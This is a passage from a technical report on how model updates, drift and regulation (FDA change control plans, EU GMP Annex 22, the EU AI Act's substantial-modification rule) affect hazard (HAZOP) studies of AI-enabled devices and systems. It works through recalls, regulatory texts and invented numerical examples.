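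A later Waymo recall shows why incidents belong on that list. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars entered freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area where construction was under way, following six similar events in Phoenix in April. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and attributes the behaviour to the cars failing to recognise construction zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It does not link the fault to any one update. Waymo may well have included construction zones in its analysis, since they are a familiar hazard, but a query that starts from a software change would have had no particular change to start from. Waymo learned of the problem from events on the road, and it restricted freeway driving until it had a correction.

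When engineers know about a change, a short guide-word review of the altered part can identify hazards that the query cannot return. With Waymo's new prediction method, a team might have asked what happens if the software makes no prediction for a bus, makes it late, or predicts that a waiting bus is about to leave. For each case, the team would trace the effects through every feature that uses the prediction. Before the release, the team would give any new hazard its own row, claim and tags so that the next query could find it.

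## Medical devices with pre-approved changes and drug plants with frozen models

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla and Waymo did not need a regulator's approval before releasing their faulty updates. The maker of an AI-enabled medical device generally needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and again before any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA took a median of 162 days to authorise such a device in 2024. At that pace, a manufacturer that retrained its model twice a year would spend most of the year waiting for authorisation.

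US law now lets the FDA approve some changes to medical devices in advance. European drug regulators have proposed a stricter rule for medicine factories, which would bar models in critical roles from learning while in use.

### What a change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan lists the changes a manufacturer intends to make to a device after it goes on sale. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces this arrangement to a 2022 law.

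The agency explained what it expects in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, reports that the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the reissue includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the 2024 text did. The FDA's August 2025 issue also keeps the plan's three parts, which the 2024 text describes in detail:

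1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the changed device must reach. It states how often updates will come, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people and software doing the training.
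3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests control those risks, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

Under the protocol, the manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. This guards against the slow decline in the Cursor example, where every version was only slightly worse than the one before. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the old version in place.

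The impact assessment is the part closest to a HAZOP. The FDA expects manufacturers to prepare it within their existing quality systems, and a company could use guide words to prepare it.

### Which changes fit

The FDA wants a plan to contain a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, adding a simple input such as the patient's age, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The device must keep its intended use.

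A manufacturer needs to check a change against the ordinary rules, and will probably need a new submission, if the change is not in the plan or is not made the way the protocol describes. The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, four of which appear below.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that warns when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | The retrained model can also predict instability, and the maker wants to say so |
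| Software that analyses skin lesions | It runs on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | It uses a heat-sensing camera, or gives its results directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining improves the advice for patients with one condition | The maker does the same retraining but uses a different method to decide the right answers |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining raises sensitivity | The software also looks for collapsed lungs |

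In the patient-monitor example, the FDA calls for a new submission because the maker wants to advertise the new ability. A HAZOP team should reopen the study as soon as it learns of the ability, whatever the label says. If the alarm sounds before the patient's condition changes, a nurse may find nothing wrong and silence it. The early alarm would be a deviation under the guide word EARLY, and it would weaken the alarm as a safeguard.

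Breaking the plan has legal consequences, even though the guidance is not binding. The FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and it can seize such products. Changing the plan also usually requires a new submission.

### Updates without a person in the loop

The FDA will consider plans under which software retrains and updates the device automatically. It warns that these devices are more complex, suggests that manufacturers limit what automatic updates may do, and advises them to talk to the agency early. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan "is not blanket permission for autonomous learning". According to *AEGIS*, manufacturers in practice generally lock their models once a device is on the market.

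Frequent automatic updates would also make the test data less reliable over time. A device that updated itself daily would be tested on the same hidden cases hundreds of times a year, and the process would gradually favour versions that happened to do well on them. The manufacturer would have to keep collecting new cases.

Some developers now use a language model to grade another model's answers and choose between candidate updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no standard for validating such a grader, and proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of each model-selected update they make under a plan. A 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices raises the possibility of repeating benchmark tests after a modification, but it does not specify what evidence a model-selected update needs.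 In a HAZOP, the grader would be a separate safeguard, and updating it would reopen every row that relied on its scores.

### Two updates judged against one plan

In this invented example, a hospital uses software that examines head scans and moves those with signs of bleeding to the top of the radiologist's queue. The original version finds 92 percent of bleeds and leaves 90 percent of other scans in the ordinary queue. Its pre-approved change plan allows two retrainings a year on scans of adults from listed scanners. Each new version must pass a test on 2,000 hidden scans, 500 of which show bleeding.

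| Limit in the plan | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Training scans come from adults on listed scanners | 40,000 new adult scans | The same scans plus 6,000 of children |
| The label stays the same | Yes | No, the maker adds children |
| Finds at least 92% of bleeds | 94% | 96% |
| Leaves at least 88% of other scans in the queue | 89% | 91% |
| Finds at least 88% of bleeds on every make of scanner | Lowest result 90% | Lowest result 93% |
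| Outcome | Release under the plan | New submission |

Update B scores better on every test but falls outside the plan. The hidden scans all come from adults, so its scores don't measure how well it would work for children. Update A stays within the limits even though it produces slightly more false alarms than the original.

A HAZOP team could do much of its work on Update A before anyone trained it. For example, in the row for the deviation NO, where the software fails to flag a bleed, the team could decide which parts a routine retraining might affect and which results would require the team to meet again.

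| Part of the row | Judgement before retraining | Result that reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| Design intent | Holds, because the patients and purpose stay the same | A new patient group or a new label |
| Causes | The new version may miss bleeds that the old one found | Any new miss of a large bleed |
| Consequences | Hold; the scan waits in the ordinary queue | A longer queue |
| Safeguards | A radiologist reads every scan within an hour | A measured wait of more than an hour |
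| Risk ranking | Holds if the software finds at least 92% of bleeds | A lower result |

The entry for causes adds a limit that the plan lacks. The old version found 460 of the 500 bleeds and Update A finds 470, but the update could have corrected 25 old misses and introduced 15 new ones. If those 15 were all thin bleeds that tired radiologists also tend to overlook, the human reading would be a weaker safeguard for the cases the software had started to miss, and Update A would still meet every limit in the plan.

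### An authorised plan in use

Fibresolve is a device that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested the second version under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes the device.

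The update was much larger than a routine retraining. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network of a different design, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air they can breathe out). If these data are missing, the device uses version 1.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same minimum performance as the original device. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also had to show that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, a margin set in advance. They ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

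| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom it ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals stay well above −10, so version 2 passed. The improvement may be due to chance, since both intervals also include zero.

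The figures also show how many new errors the update made. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and in each case one version must have been right. Version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so it corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. The limits apply to overall rates, so the update would have passed whoever those two patients were. A HAZOP team would want to know whether the two had anything in common.

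The new inputs also add causes to the worksheet. Falling back on version 1 protects against NO breathing measurement, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report separate results for the 29 patients who lacked one. The fallback does not protect against OTHER THAN, for instance if a clerk enters another patient's measurement, and the researchers report no test with wrong values.

Another weakness is the age of the test data, which come from patients who entered the source registries and trials between 2005 and 2018. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but it cannot show whether either version handles later changes in scanners or patients.

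### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Almarie and colleagues found a higher rate for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 percent. The two studies probably counted differently, because if both were right about the same set of devices, only 15 of the 626 devices from the rest of the three years would have had plans. On either count, most manufacturers still have to ask the FDA about each significant change or leave the model as it is.

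Dabek and colleagues also checked what the plans disclosed. Ninety percent reported a list of modifications, 83 percent a protocol, 74 percent a way of notifying users, and 72 percent an impact assessment. These figures show only whether an element was present, not how precise it was. A plan could count as having a list whether it promised "improved accuracy" or set a separate limit for each make of scanner.

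Of the plans that described how users would be notified, 70 percent relied on changes to the label or instructions, 33 percent on a message in the software and 30 percent on direct correspondence, with some using several methods. A hospital safety team could easily miss a revised instruction leaflet, so it would be safer for the supplier to send each notice to whoever keeps the hazard study.

The European Union may adopt the same tool for medical devices. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, manufacturers often leave their models static because an update may require a new conformity assessment. The reform would let them submit change control plans. The AI Act already has a similar exception for planned changes, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains. The main limitation, according to the reform paper, is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer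 can anticipate, and makers of innovative devices often cannot anticipate them.

### The draft rule for drug plants

EU drug factories follow a guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which covers how companies make and check medicines. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, regulators did not write the guide's 2011 annex on computerised systems with machine learning in mind. In 2025 regulators published a draft Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* presented it alongside revised rules on documentation and computerised systems.

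The draft covers static models, whose parameters stay fixed during use. In critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, companies could not use a model that keeps learning. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) explains that the draft also excludes generative AI and models with probabilistic outputs from critical applications. Companies could still use language models for less critical work.

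A language model with fixed weights does not learn in use, so its HAZOP would not go out of date through changes to the model. But the model can give different answers to the same question, so the team would need to test each question many times.

Annex 22 is not yet in force. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025 and drew roughly 1,300 comments, according to Eupry's *EU GMP Annex 22*, which predicts a final version by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still called it a draft.

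Many respondents objected to banning particular technologies. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that they preferred risk-based rules that consider what a model does and how critical that task is. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* adds that respondents supported generative AI and language models in particular. The European Medicines Agency began to reassess the exclusion and scheduled a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026. In November, a committee of PIC/S, the international inspectors' body that had consulted on the draft with the Commission, backed a new expert group on AI, according to a notice accompanying Pütz's *AI in the GMP Environment*.

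These responses do not justify continual learning, because regulators could allow language models with fixed weights in critical work and still exclude models that keep learning after deployment.

### Learning in flight

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken an approach similar to the draft annex's. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze, and excludes learning during operation. An airline could still collect data in flight for developers to train a new version on the ground. That would be a change to an approved design, so someone could review the hazard analysis before the new version flew. The paper does not ban learning in flight, but a company that wanted an aircraft to do this would have no accepted method for showing that it was safe.

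### The case for freezing a model

Freezing a model keeps it the same as the one the HAZOP team examined. Suppose a drug factory uses a camera and a learned model to reject vials that contain particles. If the model is frozen, the test results in the HAZOP worksheet still describe the model that inspects vials today. An investigator who finds a contaminated vial next year can also run its image through that model to see why the vial passed.

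A model that learned from its own decisions could make its errors worse. If it accepted a vial with a glass fragment and added the image to its training data labelled as clean, it would become slightly more likely to accept another vial with a fragment, even though no one had changed the system.

A factory can replace a static model by training a new one offline, testing it and reviewing the hazard study before installing it. Each version of Fibresolve also stays fixed until the maker replaces it. The American and European rules therefore overlap, since both can keep a model fixed between releases. A US plan lets the manufacturer analyse a replacement before training it. The rules differ most over automatic learning, which the FDA will consider and the draft annex would keep out of critical work.

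### What freezing leaves unsolved

A frozen model cannot adjust to drift. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* lists shifts in patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions that gradually make a static model less accurate. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture this gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event.

In the vial factory, an ageing lamp might cause the model to miss more contaminated vials. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 vials pass the camera each day and 100 of them contain particles. At first the model misses 1 percent of these, or one vial a day. As the lamp dims, the model's miss rate rises to 4 percent, or four vials a day. The design intent and consequences in the HAZOP still hold, but the risk ranking is wrong and the inspection is a weaker safeguard.

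The draft annex would address this by having companies monitor whether the model's inputs stay within the range they tested, and assess changes to the surrounding process as well as to the model. The factory could also send 50 vials with known particles past the camera every day. Over a week, the model should miss about 3.5 of the 350 vials when the lamp is new and about 14 when it has dimmed. If staff investigate at nine or more misses, they will raise a false alarm in about 1 percent of weeks when the lamp is new and overlook the problem in about 6 percent of weeks when it has dimmed.

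Staff would still need these checks with continual learning, because without vials whose contents they know, they could not tell whether the model was adapting to the lamp or learning to ignore particles. With such vials, they can detect the drift and either repair the lamp or train a replacement model offline. The argument for continual learning is strongest where conditions change faster than people can test a new version, which seldom happens in a factory that controls its own lighting and glass.

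A change control plan can shorten the delay when a model must be replaced. The FDA allows the protocol to include triggers for retraining, such as a measured drift in the data or a set amount of new data. For the vial model, the plan might allow retraining after nine misses in a week and specify in advance the affected HAZOP rows and the tests for each.

Such a plan would still cover only what its writers foresaw. They might expect images from a new lamp but not a supplier's switch to tinted glass. That case is fairly safe if staff notice the new glass, because it falls outside the plan and they have to stop and analyse it. A permitted retraining with an unexpected effect is more dangerous, since it can pass every test in the plan. The team should therefore look at the errors of each new version before release, and add a row to the study if those errors suggest a hazard that the plan does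 not mention.

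## When a change makes a new system under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a change can turn a product into a legally new one that must pass its assessment again. The Act calls such a change a substantial modification. A change that the provider planned in advance and had assessed does not count as one.

The rule applies to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that require third-party assessment under EU safety law. Others are used for purposes listed in the Act, in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, called its provider, must first complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

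### Two tests and an exception

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) sets out how the rule works. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a Brussels think tank, and Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg wrote the paper. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it and at least one of these is true:

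- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
- It modifies the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

Under Article 43(4) and Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the result counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. The provider may not have to repeat every test, because the Act borrows the concept of substantial modification from general EU product law. The Commission's guide to that law says a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

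Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes in such a system's performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out beforehand, had them assessed and recorded them in the technical documentation. The exception does not cover any other changes that result from the system's learning.

The provider's declared limits may be looser than a HAZOP team assumes. Suppose a provider declares that its self-learning warning system will always detect at least 85 percent of emergencies, and a hospital's HAZOP team ranks a risk as low because the system detects 93 percent. If detection falls to 86 percent, it is legally the same system, but it misses twice as many emergencies as the team assumed.

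A customer can also make a substantial modification, and then becomes the provider, with a provider's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, lists what the original provider then owes the new one, including technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. A HAZOP team would want the information about limitations and failure modes for its list of causes, but this duty starts only when someone else becomes the provider, so it doesn't help a hospital that only installs its supplier's update.

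### Later dates and missing guidelines

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exception for learning systems.

| Type of system | High-risk rules apply from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a purpose on the Act's list (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | Software that ranks job applicants |
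| Products under other EU safety laws (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | Many AI-enabled medical devices |
| Machinery | 2 August 2028, through equivalent rules that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | A driverless factory vehicle |

A system put on the market before its compliance date stays outside the regulation's rules unless its design later undergoes "significant changes". Until such a change, the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation does not specify whether retraining on new data changes a design. A cautious manufacturer might therefore leave an old model unchanged to avoid the new duties, even as drift makes it less accurate.

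The Commission must publish guidelines on applying the substantial-modification rules, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* sets out. A Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists them among its planned documents, and MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported the timetable in December 2025. The Commission does not appear to have published them by late November 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, covers the Commission's latest steps, including a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but does not mention the guidelines.

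The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems are high-risk. The guidelines deal only with that question, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Technical standards are also late. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), in an update of October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems has been published, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

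### Changes to a recruitment system

CERRE uses an invented retailer to show that it can be hard to tell whether a change is a substantial modification. The retailer buys a system that the vendor had assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. If the personnel department starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether smaller changes would count.

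In one case, the department routinely retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data are of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. CERRE leaves open whether this affects compliance. The experiments on negative flips suggest that some individual results will change even if the average does not, so the answer depends on how large a change counts, and in which group.

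Another example is a new cut-off score. The department uses a settings page provided by the vendor to lower the score an applicant needs for the shortlist. This can change the risks without changing any code or training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 percent of younger applicants and 19 percent of older ones met the old cut-off, while 40 percent and 30 percent meet the new one. Both groups are shortlisted more often, but the gap between them grows from one percentage point to ten. Changing the underwater vehicle's confidence threshold could similarly weaken a safeguard without anyone retraining the detector.

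The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model the system runs on with a newer version that markedly changes the system's accuracy. According to CERRE's analysis, this change is substantial only if the initial assessment did not anticipate it and the exception for continued learning does not cover it. The model's developer follows separate rules, such as the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but these do not determine whether the recruitment system has become a new system.

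All three answers depend on what the vendor wrote in the first assessment. CERRE points out that vendors therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to write it. A broad assessment lets them make more changes later, much as a loose specification would let the refinery call almost any retrained model a replacement in kind. But as with a change control plan, a vendor can foresee a type of change without knowing what errors a particular update will cause.

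It can even be unclear when a change has taken place. CERRE says an A/B test on a live service could count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, and only deployment might require a new assessment before the test begins. The distinction hardly matters for a HAZOP, because the users who receive the new version face its hazards either way.

### Four layers and three criteria

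CERRE proposes that the guidelines sort changes by the layer where they occur. This report adds the right-hand column below, which applies the layers to HAZOP.

| Layer | CERRE's examples | Where a HAZOP team might look first |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning on other data, training on new human feedback, a different architecture, making the model forget something | Causes |
| System | New external tools, further data sources, revised system prompts that unlock new abilities | Design intent and causes |
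| Safeguards | Reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails, different safety thresholds | Safeguards and risk ranking |
| Organisation | New arrangements for human oversight, a different party responsible for monitoring | Safeguards that depend on people |

Changes in the organisational layer are the easiest to forget because the software stays the same. If a hospital halves the number of nurses who respond to an alarm, the alarm becomes a weaker safeguard even though the alarm itself hasn't changed. The departure of the works engineer at Flixborough was also an organisational change.

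To decide whether a change at any layer affects compliance, CERRE suggests asking whether it does one of the following:

- adds functions that create new or greater risks
- significantly affects how well the system performs its functions
- significantly affects other required qualities, such as lack of bias, robustness or interpretability

These criteria would help with the retailer's cases, but much depends on the word "significantly". CERRE would add numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that do and do not qualify, modelled on existing EU guidance for medical software.

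A HAZOP team might find the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (the EU's law on the security of digital products) more useful, which CERRE also recommends as a template. Its questions about a software update are whether there are new ways to attack the product and whether the likelihood or impact of a known risk has changed. These correspond closely to the causes, consequences and risk ranking in a worksheet row. They cover only cybersecurity, so a team would have to widen "attack" to include accidents.

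CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, so that fear of a new assessment does not deter companies from improving their systems. It also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, which would address the legal equivalent of creeping change. CERRE warns that these checks would add to the compliance burden, and it does not say how often to do them or how to measure the cumulative change.

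Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input. Companies that develop or use AI would save money if more updates counted as routine, which is a reason to read that recommendation with some care. But CERRE states that the members bear no responsibility for the contents, and they have no obvious reason to want the backstop.

### A recalibrated risk score in a hospital

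CERRE's most useful example for a HAZOP team is a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own assessment, and the hospital's information system transfers results between them.

| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery | Nothing |
| B | Suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation | A's risk rating |
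| C | Warns ward staff when a patient is deteriorating | A's risk class, which sets how readily the alarm sounds |
| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of the chance of deterioration |

C uses a tight threshold for high-risk patients, so a small change in their vital signs sets off the alarm. It uses a looser threshold for low-risk patients, so nurses get fewer false alarms.

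A's vendor then recalibrates A on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. An approved change control plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C may now receive scores outside the range their vendors tested, and C may perform worse even though C itself has not changed.

CERRE gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the hospital operates on 1,000 elderly patients a year, and A classes anyone who scores 10 percent or more as high-risk. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats the score as the chance that the patient will deteriorate on the ward.

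| Patients | Number who deteriorate | Old score and class | New score and class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 frail | 40 (16%) | 16%, high | 16%, high |
| 150 moderately frail | 12 (8%) | 12%, high | 8%, low |
| 600 fit | 12 (2%) | 2%, low | 2%, low |

The old version overestimated the risk for the middle group, and the new version estimates it correctly. The update is an improvement by any test of A alone, but it also moves 150 patients from C's tight threshold to its loose one.

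Suppose that at the tight threshold, the alarm sounds in time for 95 percent of patients who deteriorate, and also sounds for 30 percent of patients who stay well. At the loose threshold, these figures are 75 percent and 10 percent.

| Yearly result for C | Before A's update | After A's update |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the loose threshold | 600 | 750 |
| Deteriorating patients on the loose threshold | 12 | 24 |
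| Late or missing alarms, all patients | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Late or missing alarms, moderately frail patients | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| False alarms, all patients | 163 | 136 |

There are about 27 fewer false alarms a year, which the nurses would welcome, but two or three more patients a year deteriorate without a timely warning, all of them in the middle group. A hospital might decide that this trade-off is reasonable, but nobody has made that decision here.

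The estimate of 8.0 may also be too low. C's vendor measured the 75 percent success rate on fit patients, because the old version of A put no other elderly patients on the loose threshold. If moderately frail patients deteriorate with less change in their vital signs, C might catch only half of them in time. The yearly total would then be 11, almost twice the original number.

### Which rows fail

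Suppose the hospital had done a HAZOP of the whole pathway before the update, treating each system and connection as a node. The entries below are also invented.

| Node and deviation | What the study recorded | After A's update |
|---|---|---|
| Connection from A to C, OTHER THAN: the risk class is unsuitable for C | Cause: A receives another patient's record | Incomplete: recalibration is a new cause |
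| C, LATE: no timely alarm for a low-risk patient | Ranking: about three cases a year | Wrong: six cases, or more |
| The same deviation | Safeguard: nurses check low-risk patients every four hours and high-risk patients every hour | Weaker: the 150 patients also get fewer checks |
| C, MORE: too many false alarms | Ranking: 163 a year | Out of date, but on the safe side |
| B, MORE: the suggested dose is too large | Safeguard: B is more cautious with high-risk patients | Needs review: 150 patients lose the extra caution |
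| D, OTHER THAN: a patient gets an unsuitable bed | Cause: C's estimate is wrong | Holds if C calculates its estimate from vital signs alone |

The nurses' checks are the most worrying entry. Both the checks and the alarm depend on A's risk class, so the update weakens both for the same patients, even though the checks look like an independent safeguard.

Assessing each system separately would find none of this. A's vendor compares the new version with A's approved limits, and the new version passes. C's vendor has made no change, so it has nothing to assess. The hospital uses both systems as their vendors intended. The legal test compares a system with its own assessed baseline, and nobody assessed a baseline for the four systems together. CERRE acknowledges that it is not obvious where the modification lies in such a case, or who is responsible for it. The Commission's draft guidelines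 of May 2026 discuss interconnected systems, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), but to classify them as high-risk.

The hospital could have found the problem before installing the update by running both versions of A on last year's 1,000 patients and listing those whose class changed. The list would have had 150 patients, all reclassified in the same direction. The hospital could then have kept sending C the class from the old version until C's vendor had tested the new version.

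Another remedy would be to lower A's cut-off for high risk from 10 to 7 percent, which would return the 150 patients to the tight threshold. But this is the same type of change as the retailer's new cut-off score, whose legal status is unclear. If it counted as a substantial modification, the hospital would become A's provider and have to arrange a new conformity assessment. To avoid that risk, a hospital might keep the less safe setting. A's vendor could prevent this problem by including a range of cut-offs in its initial assessment.

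The hospital also needs to know that an update is coming. CERRE finds that the Act barely addresses how companies should tell each other about modifications. But the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system used in it, and the European Union's 2026 amendments made breaches of that duty subject to fines. If A's vendor counts as a supplier to C's vendor, the two could agree that A's vendor will announce every recalibration and report how many patients change class. The Act does not list such notices among the required terms of an agreement.

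### A legal category and a worksheet row

The legal test determines whether a provider has to show again that its product complies. A HAZOP team has to know whether particular statements about causes, consequences and safeguards are still true. The same event can require the provider to show compliance again but leave those statements true, or the reverse.

| Event | Probable position under the Act | Effect on a HAZOP |
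|---|---|---|
| A's vendor recalibrates it under an approved plan | Same system | Several rows for B and C fail |
| A camera's lamp dims while its model stays fixed | Same system, since nobody changed it | The ranking and a safeguard fail |
| C's vendor starts to sell it for children's wards | New system, because its purpose has changed | The team reopens every row for C on those wards |
| Retraining makes a recruitment system biased against women | Possibly a new system | A study limited to physical injury may need no change |

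The camera case shows that the test in Article 3(23) does not cover drift, because it applies only to changes to the AI system itself. For drift, the Act relies on the provider's duty to monitor its products after sale, which applies whether or not anyone modifies them. A HAZOP team that obtained the monitoring results could use them to decide when to review its study.

Many systems with a HAZOP also fall outside the high-risk rules. The refinery's valve controller is a safety component under the amended Act because its failure could endanger people. But it would be high-risk only if it also belonged to a product whose safety law requires third-party assessment, or served one of the listed purposes. Otherwise the refinery could retrain it every spring without any duty under these rules, though the HAZOP's NO-flow row would need just as much attention.

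Even when the Act requires a new assessment, the provider can complete it without a HAZOP study, because the Act requires risk management but leaves the method to the provider. The hospital's HAZOP study also belongs to the hospital, and A's vendor may not know that the nurses use A's risk class to plan their rounds. A certificate for the new version would show the HAZOP team that the vendor had checked A against the Act, but the team would still have to check the connection to C.

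A general-purpose chat assistant that its provider never sold for a high-risk use has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed purpose to compare a later version with. CERRE describes an update that gives such an assistant tools and the ability to plan, after which it might take part in high-risk work without anyone having chosen that use. The Act's rule on changes of purpose is written for cases where someone made that choice.

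A HAZOP can provide the missing baseline, because the customer writes the design intent. The refinery could state in its study that the alarm explainer may describe alarms but not silence them or change a set point. If a new version had access to the control system, the team would know immediately that the node no longer matched its design intent, regardless of who was legally the provider.
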